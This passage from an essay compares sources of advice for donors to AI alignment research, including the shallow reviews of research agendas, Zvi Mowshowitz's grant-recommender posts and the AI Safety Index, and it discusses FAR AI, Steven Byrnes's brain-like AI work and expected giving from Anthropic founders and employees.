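Arb Research, a small research firm that Leech co-founded, made the 2025 edition with money from Coefficient Giving. The team collected more than 3,000 links with software and used a language model to filter and sort them. The model left out too much, so people reviewed a larger selection by hand. Ten friends read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

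The team spent only about two hours on each listing, so they call the review shallow. They warned that omitting a paper or researcher was not strong evidence against them.

Companies have their own section, which lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. The OpenAI part names its safety teams and some of their members, links to criticism, and notes that the company has no public alignment agenda. This is fairly similar to one of Larks's entries. Charities have no such section, so donors can look up these companies, which don't need donations, more easily than the charities that do.

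The number of outputs varies widely between agendas, from 57 for attempts to provoke bad behaviour in current models and 44 for a method of separating a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts to only two or three for several others. These counts don't measure quality, and the 2024 edition had already warned that "activity is not the same as progress". That edition declined to judge the work and instead linked to one researcher's list of favourites. One commenter had argued against publishing the review because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress.

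Larks's paragraphs on papers were useful to donors mainly because they included an opinion. The listings don't, so readers have to do most of the evaluation themselves. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, names three researchers and estimates the full-time staff at between 2 and 20. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), about using simple tools to catch problems such as hidden goals, lists names including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A student could use these lists to find papers, but they don't show donors who works on the subject full-time or needs a grant.

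No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, but the series may not have ended, since the 2024 edition came out on 29 December.

### Advice based on grant applications

In 2021, while Larks was still writing the reviews, Nuño Sempere explored whether numerical estimates of impact could be another way to compare organizations. Sempere published short evaluations of nine organizations concerned with the long-term future, including CSER and the Future of Life Institute. The evaluations set out many of the questions that anyone making such estimates would have to answer. But Sempere, like Larks, had no common unit for the organizations' work, and did not reach figures that could rank the nine.

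More recent advice has relied less on published work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) drew on his three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's recommenders judge how much good further grants to each applicant would do. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many of the applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support.

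A recommender directly considers what the next dollar would buy, which Larks found the hardest question and which donors can learn little about from published papers. For example, a recommender might think a first grant of $100,000 would do 10 units of good at charity A and a second would do 4, while at charity B the first would do 7 and the second 6. Charity A looks better on average, with 7 units per grant against 6.5. But if each charity has already received one grant, the next should go to B, where it would do 6 units of good rather than 4.

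Applications have their own weaknesses as evidence. They describe what an organization hopes to do, and the organization has an incentive to make its plans sound good. Most are also private, so readers cannot check a recommender's opinion of an application as they could check Larks's opinion of a paper.

Mowshowitz recommended the Effective Institutions Project, which advises large donors whose interests range from AI safety to global health. He acknowledged that he had not been able to review its advice to donors, and that his confidence came from what he had seen of its other work. The recommendation is therefore useful mainly to readers who trust his judgement, since it offers little other evidence.

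He wrote his post for people with many different priorities, and he wanted them to look for organizations whose methods they thought most effective. It therefore helps most once a donor has a view about which kinds of research are worth supporting. The shallow reviews might help donors form that view, but they avoid saying which agendas are best.

SFF does not accept donations, so donors also cannot leave the decision to its recommenders, though SFF does look for partners willing to act as funders in a future round. Small donors can delegate to Manifund's regrantors, who publish their reasons, or use Giving What We Can's assessments of funds.

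The Future of Life Institute hopes its AI Safety Index will push companies to improve. A panel of experts grades them on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and how much information they share. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade of the seven companies, a C+. A donor might use the grades to find problems that companies are neglecting, but the index does not identify charities that could help.

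### Looking up one organization and one agenda

The entries on FAR AI, which does technical research on making AI systems harder to exploit, illustrate what these sources offer. Larsen and Lifland listed four leaders and perhaps five engineers in 2022. The first shallow review listed about 10 staff and an income of $1.5 million for 2022. The 2024 edition listed 25 staff and about $10.3 million in announced funding for 2023 and 2024, from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Future of Life Institute.

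That funding averages about $5.1 million a year over the two years, more than three times the income for 2022. But some of the grants may have been for later years, and the review doesn't cover reserves. A donor could tell that FAR was growing quickly, but not how long its money would last.

FAR has no section of its own in the 2025 edition. Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy, two of the researchers from its 2024 listing, are listed under lie detectors for AI, but a reader looking for all of FAR's work would have to search about 70 agendas for its staff.

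A guide based on SFF applications could add an informed opinion about FAR's plans. SFF's earlier support suggests that at least one person involved in its grants thought well of FAR, but after such fast growth, this is weak evidence about the value of another grant. In the entries, Larks tried to compare an organization's papers for the year with its spending and to show how long its money would last, but neither the map nor this kind of guide would do either for FAR.

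Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI is a harder case because few people work on the subject. Byrnes wants to find out how the human brain produces social and moral instincts, partly so that designers could give something similar to an AI that learns as people do. In his latest yearly report, *My AGI safety research* (2026), he argues that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is different from and more powerful than today's language models.

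The value of his research depends heavily on that prediction. In 2022 Larsen thought there was about a 30% chance that human-level AI would be brain-like. He still thought it was very good that some people were working on it, and that the research was less likely than most to help anyone build dangerous AI.

Byrnes's agenda has been hard to track across the reviews. Larsen and Lifland called it "Brain-like-AGI Safety" and counted about four researchers. The first shallow review listed it as "Social-instinct AGI", with one researcher and funding from the Astera Institute. The 2024 edition left it out until Byrnes pointed this out in a comment. The 2025 edition listed it as "Brainlike-AGI Safety", with six outputs.

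A donor can learn from the maps why Byrnes's research might matter and where to read it. A guide to organizations may not cover it, since Byrnes does most of the work himself and already has a sponsor. His own reports are the best source on his plans, but he is not an independent judge of them. A donor would still need someone to assess whether the research is going well and whether more money would attract other capable people to it.

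### New donors from Anthropic

Many more people may soon want this kind of advice. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market listing. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing's valuation of $1.5 trillion.

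Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for some of this giving. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organizations in the world.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to alignment research. Pollard found charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hoping for a share, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. But even 0.1% of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

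These donors will need different advice than Larks's readers do. A small donor can just pick one charity, but an employee with $2 million to give could have funded AI Impacts for three years at the level it planned to spend in 2022. That employee would need to know how quickly each charity could use more money.

Many of the employees can judge technical research and know the people who do it. Larks worried that such insiders would fund their friends. Employees who still own Anthropic shares also have a financial interest in its success, which could make it harder for them to fairly judge a charity that criticizes Anthropic or wants to slow it down.
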